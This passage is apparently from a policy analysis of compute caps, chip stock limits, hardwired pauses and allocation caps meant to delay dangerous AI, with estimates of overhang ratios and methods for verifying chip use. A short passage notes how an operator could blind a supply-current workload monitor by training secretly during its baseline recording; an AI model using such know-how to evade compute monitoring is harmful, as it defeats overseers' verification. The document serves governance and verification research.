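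A growth cap also differs from a pause because the company keeps advancing under it. Gan doesn't model a growth cap, but the same equations give a rough estimate if the cap covers all the company's research compute. Suppose the cap limits growth to 1.5 times a year, applies only for the first 12 months and then disappears. The cap adds about 0.01 to the cumulative hazard and the catch-up removes about 0.05, so the probability of catastrophe falls by about one point. If the cap stays in force throughout, the period lasts about 25 months and there is no catch-up. The probability then rises from 75 to about 85 percent if safety research achieves nothing, and falls to about 68 percent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. Capped growth falls further behind unrestricted growth every month, so the cap slows the company most at the end, when each month is most dangerous. On these assumptions,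 the main danger of a growth cap is the time spent under it with dangerous models, and the jump at the end reduces the risk.

That conclusion depends on the monthly risk from step hazard being proportional to speed. Gan says the overhang worry could be right if it isn't.

In the equations, a 12-month pause at the start breaks even if step hazard rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed, so that moving twice as fast makes each month about three times as risky. If step hazard rose with the square of speed, the catch-up would add about 0.29 to the cumulative hazard, more than the 0.173 that the pause saves. Nobody has evidence on the true exponent, but a value above 1.6 seems plausible because people need time to notice a fault, understand it and repair it.

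When risk rises faster than speed, the safest speed lies between zero and the maximum. If the risk from speed rises with the square of the speed v, the total risk per unit of capability is h/v + c × v, where h is the background risk per unit of time and c is a constant. The first term is large at low speeds and the second at high speeds, and their sum is smallest when v is the square root of h/c.

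Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach a similar view of technology in general. Once any dangerous technology exists, stopping growth is not safe. They find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth would raise consumption without adding to the total risk, so society has nothing to gain from slowing down. Their 2024 version gives two reasons why faster growth can lower risk. It shortens the time spent at each level of technology, which is also why the catch-up helps in Gan's model, and it makes societies richer and so willing to give up more for safety.

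This work is a reason not to assume that a slower path must be safer, but it gives less support to a sudden catch-up. A few months of very fast AI progress would give a society little time to become richer and spend the money on protection. If there is a safest rate of progress, developers released from a cap could easily exceed it.

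## The case for limiting total compute or the chips themselves

A cap on training leads to a sudden jump only if many spare chips are available when the cap ends. One remedy is to limit the chips as well. If the chip stock grows by a factor of s each year and the largest permitted run by a factor of g, the overhang ratio after t years is

ratio = (s ÷ g)^t

In the earlier example, the ratio reached 2.4 after three years. A stock cap that allowed the same 1.5-fold yearly growth as the training cap would hold it at 1. A freeze on chips would bring it down to 0.3, so companies would run short of training chips before they reached the legal limit.

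So a stock cap can prevent an overhang without stopping chip production. Its drawback is that, unlike a training cap, it also limits the chips people use to run finished models. In the example, the stock would grow to 3.4 times its original size in three years instead of 8 times, leaving users with less than half the computing power they would otherwise have had.

Catch-up would also be slower after a stock cap ended, because companies would again face the three-pool model's 10-month wait for hardware.

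A second reason to limit chips is that running more copies of a model takes more chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now* points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights (its internal numbers), anyone can remove the safety training at negligible cost, and nobody knows how to prevent this. If a dangerous model's weights were published, the chip supply would be one of the few remaining limits on how many copies people could run.

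Plans to halt dangerous AI generally either limit access to large numbers of chips or monitor what the chips are doing, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Four recent designs combine the two in different proportions.

### A limit on each run and each system

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposed two hard limits meant to prevent superintelligence. The total computation behind any model's output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anyone had used for a model at the time. The model could not run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, the full speed of about 100,000 H100s. Governments could adjust both limits later.

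The number of chips allowed depends on how regulators measure computing power. Aguirre roughly equates 1,000 H100s with about 100 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, for inference. At that rate, 10,000 B200s would reach the limit. The tenfold difference probably reflects the lower-precision arithmetic that newer chips can use for inference, so a rule in FLOP/s would have to specify which precision counts.

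Aguirre's rate limit applies to each AI system, meaning a set of connected neural networks and other software. It does not limit the total across a company's systems. A company with a million H100s could run ten systems at the limit and could keep buying chips to run more.

Even one system could be very large. By the earlier formula, 100,000 H100s could run up to 5 million copies of a model the size of Llama 3 70B on short tasks. Regulators would have to decide whether copies that exchange only written reports belong to the same system. If those copies count as separate systems, a company could split its automated researchers into ten groups and stay within the law.

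The overhang ratio would grow faster under these limits than under a growth cap. If the training limit stayed at 10^27 FLOP and the chip stock doubled every year, the ratio would reach 8 after three years.

Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips themselves. Each chip could carry a list of the chips it may connect to, which would limit cluster size, or it could need a new license after a set amount of computation. Such locks could stop a company from secretly combining its chips. They would not help if a government repealed the limits, because it would presumably release the locks too.

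The networking locks also have a technical problem. Training methods that need little communication between chips are improving quickly, and startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published analysis of what limit on communication would block frontier training while permitting other large-scale computing.

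### Low thresholds and inspected sites

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has proposed a much stricter design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

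The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of full speed, they would complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24. An owner within the chip limit could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but would find it very hard to break the prohibition.

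Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the monitored sites, where companies could still use them to run existing models. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, since otherwise companies could train more capable models every year under a fixed training limit.

This design creates a large overhang on its first day because it sets the limit far below what developers can already do. If the largest run before the agreement was 10^27 FLOP, the ratio of the largest feasible run to the largest legal one starts at 1,000. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could complete the largest legal run in about seven hours. If tracked chip production continued and the stock doubled every year, the ratio would reach 8,000 after three years.

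A fallback is to stop making the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to enforce AI agreements, describes halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track and, in the worst case, halting production of all new AI chips. This looks feasible because so few companies are involved. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. Secret production would become easier if a dangerous model needed so much less computing that simpler chips would suffice.

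A production halt would stop the ratio from growing, but it would only come down as old chips failed or governments removed them.

Limits on training and chips are much easier to enforce before anyone has built a catastrophically dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar regime, in which people may keep running existing models because none of them is that dangerous. If such a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor inference and bring even small clusters under control, which might be prohibitively difficult.

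### Chips that cannot train new models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause, a stop of about ten years on training new frontier models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Under the pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would specialize in the operations needed for inference and restrict some needed for training. Manufacturers could also design the new chips to run only models that had passed safety tests.

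*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (an op-ed by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, which Mint ran in English) also describes chips with a single approved model built permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want hardware tied to a model that a better one will soon replace. A long pause would make these chips a safer purchase.

Once factories were making enough inference-only chips, governments would phase out the old training-capable ones so that nobody could use them in a renewed race. Of the four designs, this one deals with the overhang most directly, because the stock of training-capable chips would shrink while the number of chips available for inference could keep growing. How well this works depends on how impractical it is to train a model on inference-only chips.

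General-purpose inference chips add to the number of copies of a new model that could run as soon as somebody trained it, but chips with an old model built in don't, because they could never run the new one.

The old chips would remain dangerous during the changeover, which could take years. Governments would have to find and register nearly all of them. Fithian expects tax and sales records to make this manageable, because businesses want to deduct the cost of such expensive equipment, but Eichengreen and his co-authors warn in the op-ed that the pause might fail if the census is not complete enough.

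A few missing chips would matter little at first. Fithian estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip matched an H100 and ran at 40 percent of full speed, the run used at least 4 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips are faster, so the true figure could be close to or above Aguirre's limit. A cheater who wanted to go further would have to occupy a huge cluster for months while pretending to use it for something else.

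The hardwired pause would leave the chip factories in place. They would make inference-only chips, probably with much of the same equipment, and could return to training-capable designs after the pause. Developers would then have to wait for new chips, which would take much longer than switching over existing ones, but once production resumed, a large chip industry could rebuild the stock quickly.

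### A growing stock under joint control

*AI 2040: Plan A* accepts a large chip stock and tries to stop either superpower from misusing it. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and put all of them in data centers that both sides can audit (*Introducing Plan A*).

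The plan also limits how quickly the world may add computing power and robots. *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast* describes auctions in which companies bid for permits, and the proceeds would fund a dividend for citizens. This is a loose stock cap, since by Forethought's figures the stock would still almost double every year between 2033 and 2040. Frontier development would pause from 2035 to 2040. If the largest training run in 2035 matched what the chips could support, the overhang ratio would be about 27 when the pause ended.

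Under a proposal that supporters call mutually assured compute destruction, each superpower could destroy the other's data centers if it were willing to lose its own. One version would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. The threat is meant to discourage cheating, and if it works, neither side can use the accumulated chips to race ahead. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that vulnerable data centers do not necessarily make the situation stable, and that countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would bargain for their own interests.

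*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short news summary, says that audited sites would hold 98.5 percent of chips under the plan. The figure is secondhand and therefore uncertain, but even a small gap could matter. If the world had, say, 10 million H100-equivalents, the 1.5 percent outside audited sites would be 150,000, enough for a training run on the scale of Astra's if one project could gather them. According to the summary, the plan also assumes that it will take about ten years for untrackable chips to become feasible.

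*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the chip stock can safely grow throughout a long pause. More chips let a cheating country advance faster, so its rival has less time to respond. In the paper's illustrative example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends this to about 32 months, still far short of the five years in Plan A. The agreement loses value because compute grows, so freezing the chip stock would prevent the decline.

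People at the AI Futures Project are open to the MIRI treaty, which they call Plan S, as an alternative to Plan A. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate either plan. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would start by limiting how companies use their chips, then use the year gained to put either plan in place.

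### What users would give up

The simplest objection is that people get most of the benefits of chips through inference, which a strict stock cap would make scarcer and more expensive. The MIRI draft and the hardwired pause respond by letting people keep the AI they already have, but users would still lose the benefits that better models could have brought, for example in medicine. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with costs to industry and financial markets, because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller has much less reason to accept these losses.

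A fixed number of chips could still do more work every year. If engineers halved the computation needed per answer each year, the same chips could produce eight times as many answers after three years. The MIRI restrictions on algorithm research might prevent some of these gains, since a method that reduces the computation needed for inference can also help with training.

The hardwired pause also has drawbacks. If a model built into a chip turns out to have a serious fault, a company may have to replace the chip to fix the model. Eichengreen and his co-authors also warn that today's frontier developers could become privileged monopolists, because nobody could train a competing model. They suggest regulation to limit the developers' market power and internationally governed research sites where scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared work.

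### Government control of computing

Limits on chips would give governments considerable power over who may compute. Aguirre concedes his proposal looks a lot like nationalizing computation within a country. He still prefers it to a merger between governments and AI companies, which would give governments control of the most powerful AI software itself. Only a few large companies would face requirements, and inspectors could measure how much computing a cluster does without seeing the data or the models.

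*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the chip rules in Plan A with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and the pharmacies that buy from them register with the government and accept inspections, and most people don't consider this a surveillance state. The comparison works well for chip factories and giant data centers, which are few and have plenty of staff for paperwork.

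It works less well for the MIRI draft, which would require a university laboratory with 17 H100s to move them to a monitored site. Governments would use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and records of power consumption to find hidden chips, and would also police research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the current path is riskier.

These controls would also reach more people over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of the same computing performance fell by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the hardware that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $14,000 in 2035, within reach of many small businesses and some individuals. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments could stop the production of more and better AI chips with little effect on consumer hardware. That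 seems right for now, but a limit based on computing power would increasingly cover ordinary computers unless governments raised it or hardware stopped improving.

Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the limit. The same study found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If that held for frontier models, 1,000 chips could do in five years what about 100,000 can do today. A government could raise the limit to spare ordinary users or lower it to keep dangerous training out of reach, but it couldn't do both. This is the main reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware.

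Joint control also raises the problem of who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see all computing and threaten one another's chips, but includes no procedures for making decisions. If chip permits were auctioned, for instance, somebody would have to choose how many to sell, and that choice would determine how large the overhang became.

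### A hidden project among fewer chips

In the online discussion of Plan A, readers asked why governments with enough political will for such a deal would not dismantle the chip industry instead. One reader proposed destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and the machines that print chips, and dispersing the engineers who know how to build them. Another preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and leave algorithm research free, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

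A defender of Plan A thought that dismantling the industry might be as good or better, but argued that it would make covert projects more dangerous. Suppose a covert project has 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, it would gain little strategic advantage because the lawful stock is so large. If the lawful stock were 10 million chips, the hidden chips would equal 1 percent of it, and 0.01 percent after the lawful stock grew 100-fold. In a world that had given up its chips, the same project could be the most powerful AI developer anywhere, and after ten years of secret work on algorithms, it might be close to automating AI research.

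The defender did not think it was obvious which plan would do better overall. A small legal stock of chips also makes it harder to obtain 100,000 of them. If governments had broken up every large cluster into groups of 16, a cheater would need the chips from 6,250 groups, worth about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and would have to connect them secretly. If factories had stopped making AI chips, the cheater could not replace the ones that failed. A project that had hidden an intact cluster before the agreement would avoid most of these difficulties, so the initial census is especially important.

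The disagreement depends partly on which harm people fear. A large stock of lawful chips offers protection against a rival country gaining a decisive military advantage, because other countries can respond with better AI of their own. But if the fear is that somebody will build a superintelligence nobody can control, 100,000 hidden chips are about as dangerous whether the lawful stock is large or small, unless lawful developers can use a larger stock to find or stop the project. Developers could also use the lawful stock to build such a superintelligence if the agreement failed.

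### How much overhang each design leaves

The table shows the overhang ratio for each design, assuming that the largest run before the rule was 10^27 FLOP. It also assumes that the chip stock doubles every year unless the design prevents it, but the Plan A row uses Forethought's growth figures instead. The hardwired pause row assumes that the permitted run stays at 10^27 FLOP, that governments retire all training-capable chips within five years, and that inference-only chips cannot train frontier models.

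| Design | Ratio at the start | Ratio after five years | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth cap alone, 1.5 times a year | 1 | 4.2 | Slower arrival of better models |
| Aguirre's two limits | 1 | 32 | No model or system above the limits |
| MIRI draft, chip production continues | 1,000 | 32,000 | No new frontier models, inspections of small clusters |
| MIRI draft, chip production stops | 1,000 | 1,000 or less | The same, with a shrinking supply of inference |
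| Hardwired pause | 1 | 0 | No new frontier models, fewer competing suppliers |
| Plan A, during the pause from 2035 | 1 | 27 | Chip permits, no stronger models during the pause |

Only the hardwired pause removes the overhang in existing chips, and only if it lasts long enough for governments to retire them. If it collapsed after a year, most of them would remain. A halt to chip production under the MIRI draft stops the overhang from growing but leaves a very large overhang in monitored sites. Plan A's permits can slow the growth of the stock, while audits and the threat of destruction guard the chips that accumulate. Aguirre's limits do not restrain the total stock and rely on locks and legal enforcement to prevent its use in training larger models.

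High ratios are safe as long as the safeguards work. The MIRI draft has the highest ratio in the table, yet it would probably prevent a dangerous training run more reliably than a growth cap with no inspections. Its overhang would become dangerous if the coalition broke up and its members took back control of their chips.

The most direct way to prevent an overhang under a growth cap would be to let the chip stock grow only as fast as the largest permitted training run, but none of the four designs does this. Permit auctions like those in Plan A could. If the training cap rose 1.5-fold a year, governments would sell enough permits each year to increase the stock by half and replace retired chips. Users would get a growing supply of inference, and companies could not accumulate chips faster than the training cap rose.

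## The case for controlling how the chips are used

A government could limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable, instead of limiting how many chips the company buys. This allocation cap would require companies to use most of their chips for customers and safety research. More chips make inference cheaper and allow more safety experiments, so supporters would let the chip stock keep growing as long as companies can prove how they use the chips. The most detailed plan of this kind therefore starts with records of chip use.

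### Logging, classifying and publishing

Larsen and Dean want AI companies to publish regular statements of how they use their compute, and they want an independent auditor to check those statements. A company would log every job on its chips in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Depending on the type of job, the log would also record who ran it, which model and data it used, and whether the results went into training. The company would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, since a newer chip does more in an hour. Staff and AI classifiers would then identify which jobs improve capabilities.

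The capabilities category covers any work that makes models more capable, even if the work also makes them safer. This includes training runs, experiments with algorithms, data preparation, and running models inside the company to help with any of these.

The table shows the proposal's example of a disclosure before and after a company shifts compute away from capabilities research. The figures are illustrative, and the published percentages do not add up to exactly 100.

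| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share of compute used for capabilities at 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. An estimate like this depends on how much compute companies now use for capabilities, and they disclose little about that. It also depends on judgments about when the explosion would otherwise come and how strongly progress depends on compute.

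In simulations with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, cutting a company's research compute tenfold made progress about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. One of the model's main inputs, the effect of extra compute for experiments, came from a poll of AI researchers. Going from 64 to 15 percent is a 4.3-fold cut. If the same relation holds for this cut, progress would be about three times slower, and six months of full-speed progress would take about a year and a half. A one-year delay is therefore plausible if the cap covers roughly the last six months before the explosion would have come.

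### A jump of fixed size

Suppose a company has total compute K and may use a share s of it for capabilities research. If a government repeals the cap, the company can at most switch everything to research:

largest possible increase = K ÷ (s × K) = 1 ÷ s

With a 15 percent cap, the increase could be at most about 6.7 times. Reaching that limit would mean turning away every customer and ending all safety research. A return to the earlier 64 percent is more realistic, and would be an increase of about 4.3 times (64 ÷ 15). The increase doesn't depend on the size of the chip stock, so it would be the same after one year of the cap as after ten.

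Under a growth cap, by contrast, the gap can keep widening. The next table compares the two rules for a chip stock that doubles every year. It sets the research compute and the largest run before each cap to 1, and assumes the company returns to its old shares when the cap is repealed.

| Years | Research compute, 15% allocation cap | Increase on repeal | Largest run, growth cap of 1.5 times a year | Increase on repeal |
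|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 30 | 4.3 | 17 | 7.5 |

For the first five years, the allocation cap is the tighter restriction and has the larger potential jump. After that, the positions reverse. If the stock tripled every year, they would reverse after about two years.

A fixed bound lets permitted research compute grow as fast as the chip stock. In this example, the company is back to its old level of research compute after about 25 months, and from then on the cap only keeps it below what it would otherwise have had. A government could prevent this by lowering the share every year, but the gap between permitted and potential research compute would then widen. To hold research compute to 1.5-fold yearly growth while the stock doubled, it would have to cut the share by a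 quarter each year, from 15 percent to about 3.6 percent after five years. Returning to 64 percent at that point would increase research compute about 18-fold.

A strict cap also leaves a larger gap from the start. One version of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That leaves 5 percent for capabilities research, which could grow up to 20-fold in compute if the cap were repealed.

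The bound covers only the chips that a company already controls, and the company might rent more after repeal. Most AI compute is probably outside the frontier companies, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. But Epoch AI also thinks the top companies may capture a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would leave less for them to rent.

The two caps also restrict different activities. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small part of spending on research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A growth cap on the largest run would not restrict the rest, which includes experiments, but an allocation cap would. However, an allocation cap does not limit the size of any single run. A company whose largest run had used a tenth of its research compute, or 6.4 percent of its total compute, could more than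 double that run on the first day of a 15 percent allocation cap by giving up most of its experiments.

### Waiting for a risk threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes shifting compute away from automated AI research only if that research becomes seriously dangerous. Its August 2026 report recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, set risk thresholds in advance. If AI systems doing research crossed one, the government would consider encouraging companies to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, new applications, safety work or society's defenses against misuse. IFP does not argue that current systems justify this. It wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, other research and customers, but opposes requiring this by law.

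If the danger never appears, waiting will have avoided any loss of research. Waiting could also put the slow period at a better time. The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather slow down late in an intelligence explosion, when haste is riskier and the models are capable enough to help with safety research, so it proposes measuring capabilities regularly and adjusting the shares.

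A threshold works only if somebody notices the breach in time. In the most worrying cases that IFP considers, large jumps in capability come every week or every day. A company that had never logged its jobs would then have to build a system for tracking its compute during the emergency. Audited disclosures would help prepare for a threshold rule even if companies stayed free to divide their compute as they liked.

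A cap in one country could also help foreign rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and argues that limits on compute would shrink this lead but probably not eliminate it. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. The same reasoning implies that an allocation cap slows AI less than the size of the cut suggests.

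Small experiments are another reason to expect this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis in which about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. A company with a million H100-equivalents could run more than 18,000 experiments of that size at once within a 15 percent cap. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the cap would restrict the large experiments that show which ideas are worth using.

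### Disputes over what counts

Much research improves both safety and capabilities, and Larsen and Dean admit that the line between them is hard to draw. Their broad definition errs on the side of counting mixed work as capabilities. This closes one loophole but gives companies a reason to avoid safety research that also improves capabilities. Mislabeling even a small share of compute could matter a great deal. If a company under a 15 percent cap labeled another 5 percent of its compute as safety research but used it to improve capabilities, it would have a third more capabilities compute than the rule allowed.

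The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding most of these disputes by requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's most advanced methods for fear of revealing them. The group would therefore start with a minimum of 5 percent of compute for safety, allow some secrets to stay unpublished and raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent once the system worked. Even then, it assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

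Accounting standards could settle some of the smaller questions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities create loopholes in rules based on compute. They propose seven principles for standards that are harder to game and do not discourage responsible precautions. One ambiguity is that the amount of calculation done in a GPU-hour varies. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, so a company could do more research in the same permitted hours by reducing idle time.

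Customers can also produce training data. A company could train on its customers' conversations, or pay an outside firm to run its model, grade the answers and send them back. The August proposal would ban both practices. The November one would instead identify the part of customer inference that feeds training, which is 2 percent in its example. Either rule would also have to limit how much customer data companies may stockpile for use after the cap ends.

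### What outsiders can check today

Within one country, checking how chips are used may not need new technology. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties and protected whistleblowers could work, but would prefer to place auditors inside the companies. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where, as Scher points out, the United States has kept full-time government inspectors at every plant since 1978.

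Rival governments would want to verify how each other's AI chips are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could use these with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The other three are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. A country could probably evade these until engineers had developed them much further.

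An advisory brief from the United Nations (2025) is more optimistic. It lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. That seems right for the amount, since large data centers are hard to hide. For allocation, the evidence comes from small laboratory tests. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia chip and used a classifier to tell training from inference and from other computing, with 97 percent accuracy on models the classifier had not seen.

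*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that records a GPU's supply current during permitted work only, then flags anything that looks different. It caught nearly all the training in the tests, including training disguised as other work. However, the tests used one chip and a small model, and an operator who secretly ran training during the initial recording could stop the monitor from detecting training without setting off an alarm.

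Even a perfect detector of training would not be enough to enforce an allocation cap, because reinforcement learning and research by AI agents both involve a great deal of inference. An auditor has to tell whether a model is answering a customer or helping to design its successor, and the power draw may look much the same. Records of the data entering and leaving a data center could help. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that would compute a digital fingerprint of all this traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matched. They have specified the design but not built it, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

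### The chips stay where they are

An allocation cap does not reduce the number of chips available when the cap ends. In its criticism of Plan A, Forethought compares this kind of arrangement to a city that stops a fire at its gates while filling its streets with buildings of dry wood.

The fixed bound is only a partial reply, because it limits how far research compute can rise above its level under the cap, not how much compute the company ends up with. If a company's total compute doubled every year for five years and it then went back to using 64 percent for research, it would have 32 times as much research compute as before the cap, the same as if there had been no cap.

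The objection is weaker against a short cap, and Larsen and Dean want theirs mainly to gain time for a more durable agreement. After one year, a company that returned to 64 percent would have twice the research compute it had before the cap. It would have reached that level without the cap too, but with the cap it would jump there from less than half its pre-cap level as soon as it could switch the chips over.

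## How far the chip stock would outgrow capped training runs

The chip stock has recently grown faster than the yearly doubling that most of the examples so far have assumed. The overhang ratio after t years is (s ÷ g)^t, where s and g are the factors by which the stock and the permitted run grow each year, so a modest error in s becomes a large error in the ratio after a few years.

### How fast the stock has grown

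Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. It used company revenue, other disclosures and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips each designer sold each quarter, converted them into H100-equivalents and fitted an exponential trend.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a newer, lower estimate, with newly sold computing power growing 2.5 times a year since 2024. The two figures differ largely because of 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That surge is unlikely to repeat from a much larger base, so 2.5 is probably the better guide to the next few years. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may only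 reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI also has a longer series for Nvidia's chips alone, in which total computing power grew about 2.3 times a year from 2019.

The figures of 3.3 and 2.5 describe the chips sold each quarter, while the overhang depends on all the chips installed. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. By the end of 2025, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If sales now grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026, 2.6-fold in 2027 and 2.5-fold in 2028, so the simple formula's result is only slightly too low.

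### The ratio after three and five years

The table compares a growth cap of 1.5 times a year with both estimates for the chip stock. The second and last columns are multiples of the largest run before the cap.

| Years | Largest permitted run | Ratio if the stock grows 2.5 times a year | Ratio if it grows 3.3 times a year | Largest run on the old trend, 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 5 |
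| 3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 125 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 13 | 52 | 3,125 |

The confidence interval around 3.3 by itself gives a three-year ratio of anywhere from about 6 to 20. At the lower growth rate, repealing the cap after three years would allow a run 4.6 times as large as the last permitted one, slightly less than one year's growth before the cap. After five years at that rate, the jump would equal about 19 months of pre-cap growth. A looser cap of 2.5 times a year would create no overhang at that rate and would still halve the yearly growth of training runs.

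The old trend of fivefold growth a year also comes from Epoch AI, which measures it from 2020 and gives a confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. The trend is less certain for the last year or two, because the companies with the most advanced closed models have published little about their training compute since early 2025.

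On that trend, uncapped runs would be 37 times as large as capped ones after three years. To close the whole gap, a company would have to put a larger share of its chips into one run than it did before the cap. After t years, that share would have to be (5 ÷ s)^t times the old one, where s is the factor by which the chip stock grows each year. After three years, the multiple is 3.5 if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year and 8 if it grows 2.5-fold.

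Whether a company could do this depends on how large the old share was. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 145,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, or roughly 8 percent of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A company that started from that share and grew its chip stock 2.5-fold a year could return to the old trend after three years by putting about two thirds of its chips into a single run. After five years, it would need 32 times its old share, which is more chips than it would have.

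But the old trend could not have lasted that long. If training runs grow fivefold each year and a company's chips only 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of those chips doubles every year. Starting from 8 percent, it would use all of them in less than four years. The 3,125 in the last row of the table is therefore unrealistic even without a cap. Comparing a capped run with endless fivefold growth exaggerates both how much the cap holds back and how far developers could later catch up.

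### Retired, uninstalled and slow chips

Epoch AI's totals include chips that their owners have since retired. This hardly matters while the stock is growing quickly. If sales rise 2.5-fold a year, retired chips make up only about 1 percent of all chips sold if every chip lasts five years, and about 6 percent if every chip lasts three. Retirement also would not change the overhang ratio, as long as it always removed the same fraction of the stock. Retirement would become important if sales stopped growing. With constant sales and a six-year life, the stock would stop growing after six years, because each year's new chips would only replace old ones.

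Some chips have been sold but are not yet running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A steady delay makes the usable stock smaller without changing its growth rate. Somebody planning to break a cap couldn't use the uninstalled chips until a data center had room and power for them.

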